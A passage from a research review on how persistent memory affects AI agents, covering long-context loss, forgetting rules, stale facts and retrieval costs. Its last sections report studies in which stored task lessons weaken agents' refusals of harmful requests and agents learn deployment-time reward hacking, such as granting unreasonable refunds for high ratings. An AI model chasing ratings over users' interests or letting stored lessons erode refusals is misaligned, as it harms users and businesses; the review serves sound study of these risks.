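The size of the loss varies widely between models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points, though one model lost nothing. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored another set of 26 models on several skills, averaging the results over a range of text lengths. Extending that range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 8.5% and that of GLM-4.7 without reasoning by 60.5%. The loss also varied by skill. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3, but it still scored 98.0 for learning from examples in the prompt.

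The newest models may have largely solved the problem of finding items in long texts. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% at picking out one of eight similar items in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, against 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, writes that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing challenges of long contexts. The scores are OpenAI's own, and the test measures retrieval, so it does not show whether Astra reasons as well over a million tokens as it does over a thousand.

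Agents can fail to use a memory even when the text is short. In Mishra and Mishra's tests with facts that changed between sessions, a similarity search gave the agent the current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them, often because the old value appeared beside it. In customer-support tasks that needed several facts at once, an agent with the full transcript succeeded only 60% of the time.

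Not every such case is a memory failure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the refund amount correctly from memory but declined to pay it, because the only evidence that anyone had approved it was the customer's claim. The benchmark counted the refusal as a failure, but a shop worried about fraud might well prefer it.

An agent's own activity can add to the crowding over long tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, attributes the decline on such tasks mainly to agents losing track of the original goal and repeating themselves. It cites software agents that added more text to the context by rereading files and writing redundant summaries.

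### Capping the store

If crowding harms agents, limiting the number of records they keep might help. Reddy tested this in about 4,000 ALFWorld episodes, in which gpt-5-mini's weights stayed fixed and only its store of past attempts changed. Some agents kept every record, while others could keep only 50 and used different rules to choose what to delete. The simplest rule deleted the oldest record. A learned rule scored each record by features such as its age, how often the agent had used it and whether the attempt had succeeded.

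| Store | Solved per 100 tasks (average of two runs) | Solved in a run of 200 | Solved per 100 with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 86 | 182 | 88 |
| Every record | 97.5 | 192 | 95 |
| 50 records, oldest deleted first | 96 | 190 | 94 |
| 50 records, learned rule | 96 | 192 | 97 |

The cap neither lowered nor raised success measurably, so ordinary ALFWorld records don't seem to crowd one another at this scale. In one run, deleting records at random did as well as a hand-designed scoring rule. That result probably reflects ALFWorld more than memory in general, because ALFWorld's chores fall into a few families and many records can substitute for one another. Other kinds of records, such as a user's only mention of her grandmother's table, can't be replaced this way.

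Reddy then added noise by following every real record with three failed attempts at the same task. Success rates still differed too little to distinguish the kinds of memory, but retrieval quality changed. Among the five records fetched each time, the share describing a relevant success fell from 20.2% to 12.4% for the agent that kept everything and from 15.8% to 3.8% under the oldest-first rule. It hardly changed under the learned rule (16.9% to 16.6%). The failed attempts had the same task descriptions as the real records, so a similarity search ranked them highly.

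This is weak evidence for deletion. The learned rule took success into account, while the search through the full store used only similarity. A search that ranked failed attempts lower might have done just as well without deleting anything, but the experiment didn't test one. Reddy also acknowledges that the noise favoured the learned rule by design. The study covers one benchmark and one model, which solved most tasks without any memory. Its longest ordinary run produced only 200 records, far fewer than an assistant could accumulate in a few years.

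### Can anything stand out if nothing fades?

In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler argued that human memories fade because the availability of a memory tracks the odds that a person will need it. They looked at words in New York Times headlines, words in speech to young children, and the people who sent Anderson email. In each case, an item was more likely to turn up again if it had turned up often and recently. The odds fell with time along a curve much like the one for human forgetting.

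Their "rational analysis" treats memory as a search that takes effort. A mind should check the memories it is most likely to need first, and stop when the chance of needing the next one, multiplied by its value, is less than the effort of checking it. If a useful memory is worth 100 times the effort of a check, anything with less than a 1% chance of being needed isn't worth checking.

The odds also depend on the present situation. Suppose that, judging by past use alone, the odds that someone needs her passport number today are 1 to 1,000. If she is filling in a visa form, and people who need the number are 5,000 times as likely to be doing that as people who don't, the odds rise to 5 to 1, so the same record now stands out.

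Software can work out which records matter when a question arrives, so RobD's claim that nothing stands out if nothing fades is wrong as a general rule. But this gets harder as the store fills, as Michaelian argued. Suppose a search wrongly selects one irrelevant record in every 1,000. Alongside the right record, it would return about one false match from a store of 1,000 records and about 100 from a store of 100,000. To do as well in the larger store, the search would have to be 100 times as selective.

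Fading is an easy way to reduce that competition, because software can check a record's age without understanding its contents. It works well for headlines, since old news seldom becomes relevant again. But a penicillin allergy that a user mentioned once, four years ago, would score badly on both recency and frequency, even though it could still matter.

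## Old evidence, hedging and slow decisions

A record can match a question perfectly and still mislead, because the world may have changed since the agent stored it. The ideal agent in Good's theorem knows how quickly its evidence goes out of date and allows for this. Real agents often give a two-year-old remark the same weight as one from this morning.

### A coin that changes

Suppose an agent watches a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and after 100 flips it has seen 80 heads. Someone then swaps the coin for one that lands heads only 20% of the time, without telling the agent. If the agent pools all its flips to estimate the chance of heads, then after m flips of the new coin its estimate will be about

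(80 + 0.2m) / (100 + m)

This falls to one half only when m reaches 100. An agent that uses only its latest 20 flips reaches one half after 10 new flips, and after 20 it has no old flips left to mislead it.

| Flips since the swap | Estimate from all flips | Estimate from the latest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
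| 400 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The pooling agent hedges for much of this time. If it divides a stake between heads and tails in proportion to its estimate, it will split the stake evenly after 100 new flips, although those flips alone would justify putting most of the stake on tails.

The short window makes estimates less accurate when the coin never changes. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, an estimate from the latest 20 flips is typically off by about 9 percentage points, however long the agent watches. With 1,000 flips, the typical error falls to about 1.3 points. The difference matters most when the evidence is weak. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, the latest 20 flips correctly show which side is more likely only about 67% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for 1,000 flips.

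*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives a more practical example of a window. A hypothetical agent predicts electricity prices, and every month it trains a new model from scratch on the last twelve months of data. It keeps up with the market, but it wastes the computing it did in earlier months and can't acquire skills that take much longer than a year to develop.

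Neither agent in the coin example makes good use of a full record. Anyone who read all 200 flips in order would see that heads were common in the first half and rare in the second, and could work out roughly when the coin changed. The pooling agent goes wrong because it ignores the order of the flips, which a complete log preserves.

### How much to discount the past

The neuroscientists Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, worked out the best way to discount old evidence in a simple case. At each step, one of two sources, A or B, produces a noisy observation, and there is a fixed probability H that the source switches. The agent's belief, L, is the logarithm of the odds that the source is A, so L is 0 when the odds are even and positive when A is more likely.

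At each step the agent first discounts its old belief and then adds the new evidence:

Lₙ = ψ(Lₙ₋₁, H) + LLRₙ

LLRₙ, the log-likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the new observation favours A over B. The discounted belief is

ψ(L, H) = L + log[(1 − H)/H + e^(−L)] − log[(1 − H)/H + e^L]

This formula only allows for the chance that the source has just switched. If the agent gave A probability p, it should give A probability (1 − H)p + H(1 − p) before it sees anything new. When p is 0.95 and H is 0.1, that is 0.86.

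The more sure the agent is, the larger the share of its log-odds it discounts. When L is near 0, ψ is close to (1 − 2H)L, so with H at 0.1 the agent keeps about 80% of its log-odds. When the agent is very sure, ψ levels off at log((1 − H)/H), which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 if H is 0.1, and old evidence alone can't push the odds past that cap. The agent adds new evidence after the discount, so its belief can briefly go higher.

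If H is 0, the source never switches, so there is no discount and no cap. Every observation counts in full forever, which is correct for a fixed fact. If H is 0.5, the source is as likely to switch as to stay, so ψ is always 0 and the agent should use only its latest observation. If H is above 0.5, the source usually switches, so evidence that it was A a moment ago is evidence that it is now B.

Suppose the agent knows that its coin has two settings, 80% heads and 20% heads, and that the coin changes setting with probability H = 0.01 at each flip. Each head multiplies the odds on the first setting by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 80 heads and 20 tails, an agent that wrongly assumed H was 0 would reach odds of about 10³⁶ to 1. If the coin then changed, it would need about 100 flips to get back to even. With the correct H, old evidence can never push the odds past 99 to 1. Three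 tails in a row bring them to about even, and a fourth makes them roughly 4 to 1 the other way. On average, this agent changes its mind within about five flips of the coin changing. It does better than the 20-flip window partly because it already knows the two settings.

Experiments suggest that people discount old evidence in a similar way. Glaze and colleagues had volunteers judge which of two triangles had produced a star, while the source switched at different rates in different blocks of trials. The volunteers adapted to the rates, though imperfectly. In another study, *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, 76.7% of participants did better than a rule that weights all evidence equally, and 87.8% did better than one that uses only the latest sample. Assuming too many changes or too few reduces accuracy. In *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state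 inference and its brain signatures*, people assumed fewer changes in one version of a task than in another. They were more accurate in that version when changes were rare and less accurate when changes were frequent.

An agent that doesn't know how often the world changes has to learn that rate. Moens and Zénon (2019), in *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection*, point out that if an agent counts every outcome equally and has seen v successes and u failures, it needs v − u + 1 further failures before it considers failure more likely. After 80 heads and 20 tails, that is 61 tails in a row. A common remedy is to multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor w, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome. The agent's effective memory then settles at 1/(1 − w) outcomes. With w = 0.95, the memory is about 20 outcomes, and the agent's estimate in the coin example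 falls to one half after about 14 new flips.

Fixing w means guessing how often things change, so Moens and Zénon's model adjusts it instead. When new observations fit the model's predictions, it gives more weight to the past, and when they are very surprising, it moves back towards its initial beliefs. A further level of the model learns how quickly the rate of change itself is changing. The model can treat one odd result as an accident after a long steady period, but as a sign that the old pattern has ended in a volatile setting.

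Different facts also need different discounts. Kumar and colleagues give an example with two coins, where heads pays 1 and tails pays nothing. The first coin lands heads 80% of the time. The second always lands the same way, but the agent doesn't know which, and at each step there is some probability that someone replaces it with another coin of this kind. If that probability is 0.001, the agent should sometimes try the second coin, because a coin that always pays will last about 1,000 steps on average. If the probability is 0.999, whatever the agent learns about the second coin is out of date almost immediately, so it should always choose the first. A personal assistant's records also differ in how quickly they go out of date. A penicillin allergy is very unlikely to change from one day to the next, while "I'm at the airport" is out of date by the evening.

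None of these calculations requires the agent to delete anything. Glaze and colleagues' rule reduces the influence of old evidence on the current belief, but the original observations can stay in storage in case they are needed again. *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating* notes that most theories of change detection assume earlier periods no longer matter after a change. In its own model, people can retrieve what they learned in those periods, because the environment may return to an earlier state. If a user gives up meat every January, her records from last January will be more useful next January than her records from December.

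### Networks that keep learning

Rice University's business school describes the monograph by Kumar and colleagues as showing that AI systems must forget. Its experiments use a test called Permuted MNIST on networks whose weights keep changing as new data arrives. In each task, an agent had to recognize handwritten digits after the researchers had scrambled the pixels in a particular way. They also shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might count as a 5. Every second task repeated the first scramble, and each task in between used a scramble that appeared only once.

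The agents stored examples in a buffer, and at each step they trained on 16 new examples and 16 drawn at random from the buffer. The "Large Memory" agent's buffer could hold a million examples, and the "Small Memory" agent's could hold 1,000. "Reset" had the larger buffer but periodically emptied it and returned the network's weights to a random starting point. The researchers scored each agent on the examples as they arrived, so an agent gained nothing from remembering a task that never came back.

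Small Memory soon forgot the tasks that appeared only once and Large Memory remembered them, but their average accuracy was similar. Reset did noticeably worse when tasks were short, because it spent much of each one relearning. When tasks were ten times as long, it did almost as well as an agent that never reset.

The researchers then reduced the network's hidden layers from 1,000 units to as few as 10. With only 10 units, the agent that never reset became less accurate over time, and Reset overtook it. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. A network this small can't retain everything it has learned and also keep learning.

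This result is narrower than the university's summary of it. Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* states that systems with larger memories became less flexible under tight computing limits, and quotes Liu: "If a system tries to preserve everything, it can lose the capacity to adapt." But the researchers did not include Small Memory in this test, so it did not compare large and small memories. Reset erased the weights along with the stored examples, so the old weights could have caused the inflexibility. If they did, deleting the examples alone would not have helped.

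Stored examples might even help with loss of plasticity. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that training on saved examples again counters the problem. One of its experiments covered 1,000 tasks with a buffer of only 100 examples, so it does not show what an enormous buffer would do. Neither paper bears directly on an assistant whose weights stay fixed while its memory store grows. Saving another note can't reduce that assistant's plasticity, although the note may still mislead it.

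### Do language models notice outdated memories?

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of keeping old records. It uses 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Old and new statements about the cyclist match the question "Which team does he ride for now?" about equally well. When the store kept everything, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time.

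Murshed then compared two memory systems. For each of the 468 test questions, both put the same statement first. One system had overwritten older versions of each fact. The other had kept them, so they usually appeared further down the list of five statements given to a language model. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of two models answered correctly.

| Model | Old versions overwritten | Old versions kept | Old versions kept, years shown |
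|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.3 | 32.7 | 98.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9 | 68.4 | 95.7 |

Keeping old statements was very harmful here, but only when the software left out the dates. Even an ideal reader has to guess which of two undated statements is current if they name different teams and the reader doesn't know that the list puts the newest first. Qwen may have guessed that later statements in the list were newer. Moving the newest statement to the top of ordinary search results lowered its accuracy by 22.9 percentage points, while presenting the same results in reverse order turned this loss into a gain of 13.9 points.

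Some memory products don't separate outdated facts from current ones when they retrieve them. Murshed found that neither version of Mem0 he tested returned the dates on which facts were valid. Graphiti, another memory system, marks old facts as invalid, but its default search ignores the marks. When Murshed changed the search to use these marks, without deleting any facts, Qwen's accuracy on 150 facts rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

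Dates help less when nobody says that a fact has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases with 400 invented conversation histories. In one example, a user says he enjoys cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning his commute should take the injury into account.

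The researchers tested each change with three kinds of prompt: a direct question about whether the old fact still held, a request that assumed it did ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"), and a neutral request, such as for a commuting plan. The table gives percentage success rates for the simpler cases, in which both messages concern the same fact, such as where the user lives.

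| System | Asked directly | Request assumes the old fact | Neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 30.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 |
| CUPMEM | 91.0 | 78.0 | 32.0 |

Gemini scored 55.2% across all the tests, the highest of the ordinary models. It usually identified outdated memories when someone asked about them, but it often went along with requests based on the old facts. Nearly every system did worse on cases like the broken leg, where a change in one fact undermines another.

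CUPMEM is the researchers' own prototype. When new information arrives, it checks which older records the information affects and marks them as active, stale or unresolved. Stale records stay available as history. CUPMEM raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMEM was much better at rejecting false assumptions than at using the new facts in ordinary requests, so marking records as stale solved only part of the problem.

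The right answer isn't always as clear as the scoring implies. In another example, a user who was used to living in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in his boot during relentless dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that he no longer lives in Portland, but he might be on holiday. The cyclist's leg will probably heal, and his assistant will then need to know that he likes cycling to work. If either change turned out to be temporary, deleting the old record would make the assistant worse.

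Researchers disagree about why systems fail this benchmark. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new information in 77.5% of cases when the question was direct or assumed the old fact. Even when it had the new information, it failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of those that assumed the old fact. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, analysed errors on STALE and three other benchmarks and concluded that most came from failing to retrieve the evidence at all. The findings may be compatible because the two groups measured retrieval differently. Xiang and colleagues checked whether the retrieved text was enough to answer the question, while Chao and colleagues checked whether the new information appeared anywhere in the top 20 results, where LightMem usually ranked the old information first.

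### The cost of looking things up

Even a memory store with no outdated records can slow an agent down. Suppose an agent chooses between two options, and after reading n records it chooses correctly with probability Φ(0.2√n). Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x, so the agent's accuracy starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as it reads more records. A correct choice scores 1 point, and each record read subtracts 0.001 points.

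| Records read | Chance of a correct choice | Cost of reading | Expected payoff after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 25 | 0.841 | 0.025 | 0.816 |
| 76 | 0.959 | 0.076 | 0.883 |
| 200 | 0.998 | 0.200 | 0.798 |
| 400 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

The agent does best by reading about 76 records. Reading all 400 makes it almost certain to be right but leaves it worse off than reading 25. If the penalty for reading each record were ten times smaller, the best number would rise to about 171, and reading all 400 would be only about 0.02 worse than the best choice. Fast search that uses few resources therefore considerably weakens this argument against large memories. The argument is also about reading records rather than storing them, since an agent with 400 records can stop after 76.

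Delay does more harm when the world changes while the agent thinks. Many simulators pause until the agent has decided, which hides this harm. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) moves its simulator forward by the number of frames that would have passed. At 30 frames a second, an agent that thinks for two seconds acts on a scene that is 60 frames old. A slow agent can therefore act on outdated information even if every record was correct when it began thinking.

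This can change which agent is best. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response and beat a faster model called Jev in five of six types of game, but the games were paused while the models decided. The paper warns that such scores may not predict how well a model plays when the game keeps moving. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) reports that language models that chose every action in its tests were much slower and played far worse than a small model trained to imitate a stronger decision-maker. In its conveyor-belt simulation, a default action replaced any decision that came too late, so the quality of a late decision made no difference.

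A possible solution is to do the slow work in a separate process. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgileThinker, an agent that combines quick reactions with longer planning. As time pressure and difficulty rose in three simple games, it did better than agents that used only one of the two. An agent with a large memory could divide its work similarly, reacting with a few records already in its context window while a slower process searches the rest. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) argues that agents also need training under real time limits, because most of their current training involves coding, mathematics and other work where nothing changes until they act. These papers vary how long agents think but not the size of their memories.

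### Does full recall make an agent indecisive?

RobD predicted that agents with perfect recall would hedge more and act less decisively in noisy situations where decisions can't wait. But an agent that reasons correctly and has time to read its records will, on average, hedge less and act more decisively. Suppose it must decide between two equally likely states and has one record that is right 80% of the time. A second, independent record of the same quality agrees with the first 68% of the time, and the agent's confidence then rises to 94%. The other 32% of the time, the records conflict and its confidence falls back to 50%. Measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty and a certainty has 0, the agent's average uncertainty falls from 0.72 with one record to 0.54 with two.

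RobD's prediction therefore needs either bad weighting or a shortage of time. Bad weighting can cause hedging, as it did for the agent that pooled its coin flips, whose estimate was one half when the recent evidence clearly favoured tails. But equal weighting can also make an agent stubborn. The agent that wrongly assumed its coin could never change also weighted every flip equally, and it was almost certain of the wrong answer for most of the 100 flips after the swap. The same old evidence made the first agent hesitant because it was estimating a frequency, and made the second overconfident because it was choosing between two fixed possibilities.

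A large store can also do harm more simply, by making an agent miss a deadline. This happens if the agent has time to read only 50 records but has to read all 400 before it acts. It can keep all 400 without delaying its decision if it can quickly find the most relevant ones, reads those first, and acts on what it has read when time runs out.

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence of AI systems thinking instead of acting. The researchers examined 4,018 attempts by 19 models to fix real software bugs. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each attempt from 0 to 10 on how much the agent relied on internal reasoning when it should have tried something and looked at the result. Attempts with higher scores failed more often, and models trained to reason at length scored nearly three times as high as other models.

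One of the three patterns the researchers found was "analysis paralysis", in which an agent keeps writing elaborate plans and makes little progress. The other two were closer to rashness, with some agents taking several steps at once without waiting for results and some giving up because they predicted they would fail. The study can't establish that overthinking caused the failures, because hard bugs could lead to both long planning and failure. OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs when set to reason more and 21.0% when set to reason less, so more thinking was not harmful in itself. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that old reasoning can build up in the context and distort how a model reads new results. That would be a memory problem, but they did not vary how much earlier reasoning the agents kept.

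Other results count against the idea that memory makes agents stall. Reddy's household agent took about half as many steps when it had records of past tasks. In *Reasoning Shift*, longer prompts made a model's reasoning shorter, whereas endless cross-checking would have made it longer. The failures on STALE look more like misplaced confidence than hesitation. Models got credit for showing that they recognized a change in the user's situation, but they often failed by carrying out a request based on the old fact.

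Murshed's results include something closer to hedging. He calls a memory or an answer "hedged" if it gives both the current fact and an outdated one. When GLM-4.6 managed a memory system called LangMem, it often merged old and new facts into short histories, and 72.0% of the memories that came first in a search were hedged. Qwen answered correctly from those memories 61.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% when a smaller model managed the store. Again, these scores measure accuracy and do not show whether Qwen hesitated or confidently gave the wrong team.

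No study has yet isolated memory as a cause of hedging or indecision in AI agents. A direct test would give two copies of the same agent the same task and deadline, let only one discount its old records, and measure how long each took to act and how often it hedged. Both copies would also need to see the dates of their records. Otherwise, as in StaleBench, researchers could blame full recall for a problem caused by a missing date.

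## How stored mistakes spread and safe behaviour erodes

A record can also be wrong when an agent first stores it, and the agent may then use it to produce more wrong records. Many agents learn from their own past attempts. After each attempt, the software stores the task and what the agent did. When a similar task arrives, the software retrieves that record and puts it in the prompt as an example. The model imitates the example, and the software stores the new attempt, which may become the example for a later task.

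Suppose an agent gets a task right 90% of the time if its example is correct and 10% of the time if its example is wrong. If a share s of its examples are correct, its accuracy is

0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

An agent that starts with only correct examples gets 90% of its first batch of tasks right. If all those attempts become the examples for the second batch, it gets 82% right, then 75.6% in the third batch, and its accuracy eventually settles at 50%. If it could have got 60% right with no examples, it would do better without its memory from the eighth batch on.

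An imperfect filter prevents most of this damage. The agent's accuracy stays at 90% if it discards every wrong attempt, and settles at about 82% if it discards only half of them.

### Storing every attempt or only the good ones

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this loop on three agents, mostly running on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the third agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each started with 100 or 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four storage rules, with the final number of records in brackets.

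| What the agent added to its memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | Network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Every attempt | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Attempts that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

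Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the third did about the same. The quality of the records explains this. Memory size does not, because the best memories were also larger than the fixed one, about ten times as large for EHRAgent and more than six times as large for AgentDriver.

The strictest rule is also the least realistic, because the researchers used the correct answers to simulate a human checker who never makes mistakes. Approval by a language model is much easier to arrange. It nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy, but AgentDriver performed worse with it than with nothing added.

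Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this tendency "experience-following". As memory grows, it contains closer matches, so the agent copies stored outputs more closely, whether or not they are correct.

To check that errors were responsible, the researchers gave AgentDriver the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. Its performance improved at once, and the gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored every attempt or only those a language model approved. Both versions had the same number of examples about the same situations, so the difference must come from mistakes in the stored paths. With the mistakes corrected, the memory that held every attempt was nearly twice as large as the model-approved one but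 did about as well, so the extra records did little harm once they were correct.

Some agents are less sensitive to bad examples. Reddy's household agent coped with many added failures, probably because it could solve most of its tasks without memory, whereas EHRAgent seems to have depended heavily on its examples.

### When deleting records helped

Xiong and colleagues also tested rules for deleting records. One rule removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved recently. This cut EHRAgent's strictly checked memory from 1,012 records to 302 and left its accuracy at 39.0%. A second rule removed records that the agent had used several times with poor results on average. It raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% for EHRAgent and from 63.3% to 67.7% for the network agent, but only from 50.9% to 51.8% for AgentDriver. With both rules, the network agent kept 82 records, fewer than it started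 with, and still scored 63.5%.

These records had already passed a strict check, so most of the deleted ones were probably correct. They were poor examples because they resembled new tasks that needed different answers. For instance, a question about each patient's latest blood pressure might look almost identical to one about their highest but need different code. Moving such records to an archive that the system doesn't search should work just as well as deleting them.

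The second rule needs a reliable judge. When a language model decided which results were poor, the rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% and AgentDriver's from 37.0% to 34.0%. An unreliable judge can admit bad records and then delete good ones.

### How harmless work can weaken refusals

An attempt can pass a check for success and still be an unsafe example. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues had a coding agent, running on Alibaba's large model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on real software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then asked it for harmful code. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of requests. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share that succeeded in getting harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced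 what the test counted as a success.

That comparison can't show whether the strategies were responsible, because they also made the prompt longer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for prompt length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents stored lessons from harmless web and household tasks and then received harmful requests. In the control, the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the ordinary instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that succeeded.

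| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Extra length had little effect here, so the lessons caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response unsafe. Most of these lessons explained how to carry out a task, sometimes with steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a fire. They gave the agent many examples of finishing a task but none of declining one. The more lessons the software retrieved at a time, the more often the agent acted unsafely.

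Some of the increase came from greater competence. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could complete a harmful task it had previously failed at. The result is still dangerous, but the earlier safety score partly reflected incompetence.

Imitation can also make an agent too cautious. When the memory included refusals of harmful requests, the agent carried out fewer harmful tasks but also fewer harmless ones. Storing refusals therefore doesn't teach the agent to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that when lessons are chosen by whether they improve performance on the task at hand, many that look useful contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly.

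### Repeating what earned good ratings

An agent that stores users' ratings can learn to seek high ratings at the expense of the people it serves. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, where reward hacking means doing well on a measure of success in a way that defeats its purpose. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each of which gave the agent a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the agent offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply.

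Researchers gave seven models misleading histories. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven did so when the researchers removed the history. The researchers wrote the histories for the test, so these figures don't show how often misleading histories arise in practice.

The researchers also let a customer-service agent build up its own history over 100 simulated exchanges, and gave it ten test requests after every tenth exchange. Its behaviour was stable until exchange 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between exchanges 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This explanation comes from the logs of one run. They could have tested it by deleting the record of that refund and rerunning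 the later exchanges.

The agent's records may correctly show that refunds earn high ratings and still lead it to give away the shop's money. More records of the same kind would only make it more confident.

Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). The table shows the percentage of responses that were unsafe for four of these models, first without the history and then with it.

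| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok-4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In customer service, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe responses at least 90% of the time when given the history. Claude's score shows that a model can read a misleading history without following it. In sales, the other ten models were often unsafe even without the history, so the history explains only part of their behaviour there. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the replication is not independent. The tests are also small. If the 40 cases divide equally among the four fields, one case changes a field's score by 10 percentage points.

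### Separating feedback from the memories themselves

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the feedback while keeping the starting memories the same. It has 108 test cases in which users ask for advice on subjects such as health and money, and 83 in which an agent uses tools such as email. Each agent starts with a mix of sound and misleading memories and answers three related requests, storing its response after each one. In half of the runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticizes caution. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses, averaged over nine models.

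| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76.2 | 77.5 | 75.2 |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76.2 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| Tools, no feedback | 75.6 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Tools, biased feedback | 74.5 | 85.6 | 90.1 |

By the third round, biased feedback had raised the share of unsafe responses by about 10 percentage points on the advice tests and 6 on the tool tests. But most responses were already unsafe in the first round, before any feedback.

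When Xie and colleagues removed the memories, the average unsafe rate in the first round fell from 78.8% to 40.1% for the three models they tested on the advice cases. The planted memories did a lot of harm, but the requests were risky enough to mislead models without them. On the tool tests, removing the memories made almost no difference. The unsafe rate for two Qwen models rose from 77.7% to 88.6% over the three rounds without memory, and from 77.7% to 86.8% with it. The later requests were apparently harder, so the rise in the tool tests without feedback is not good evidence that a growing memory made agents less safe.

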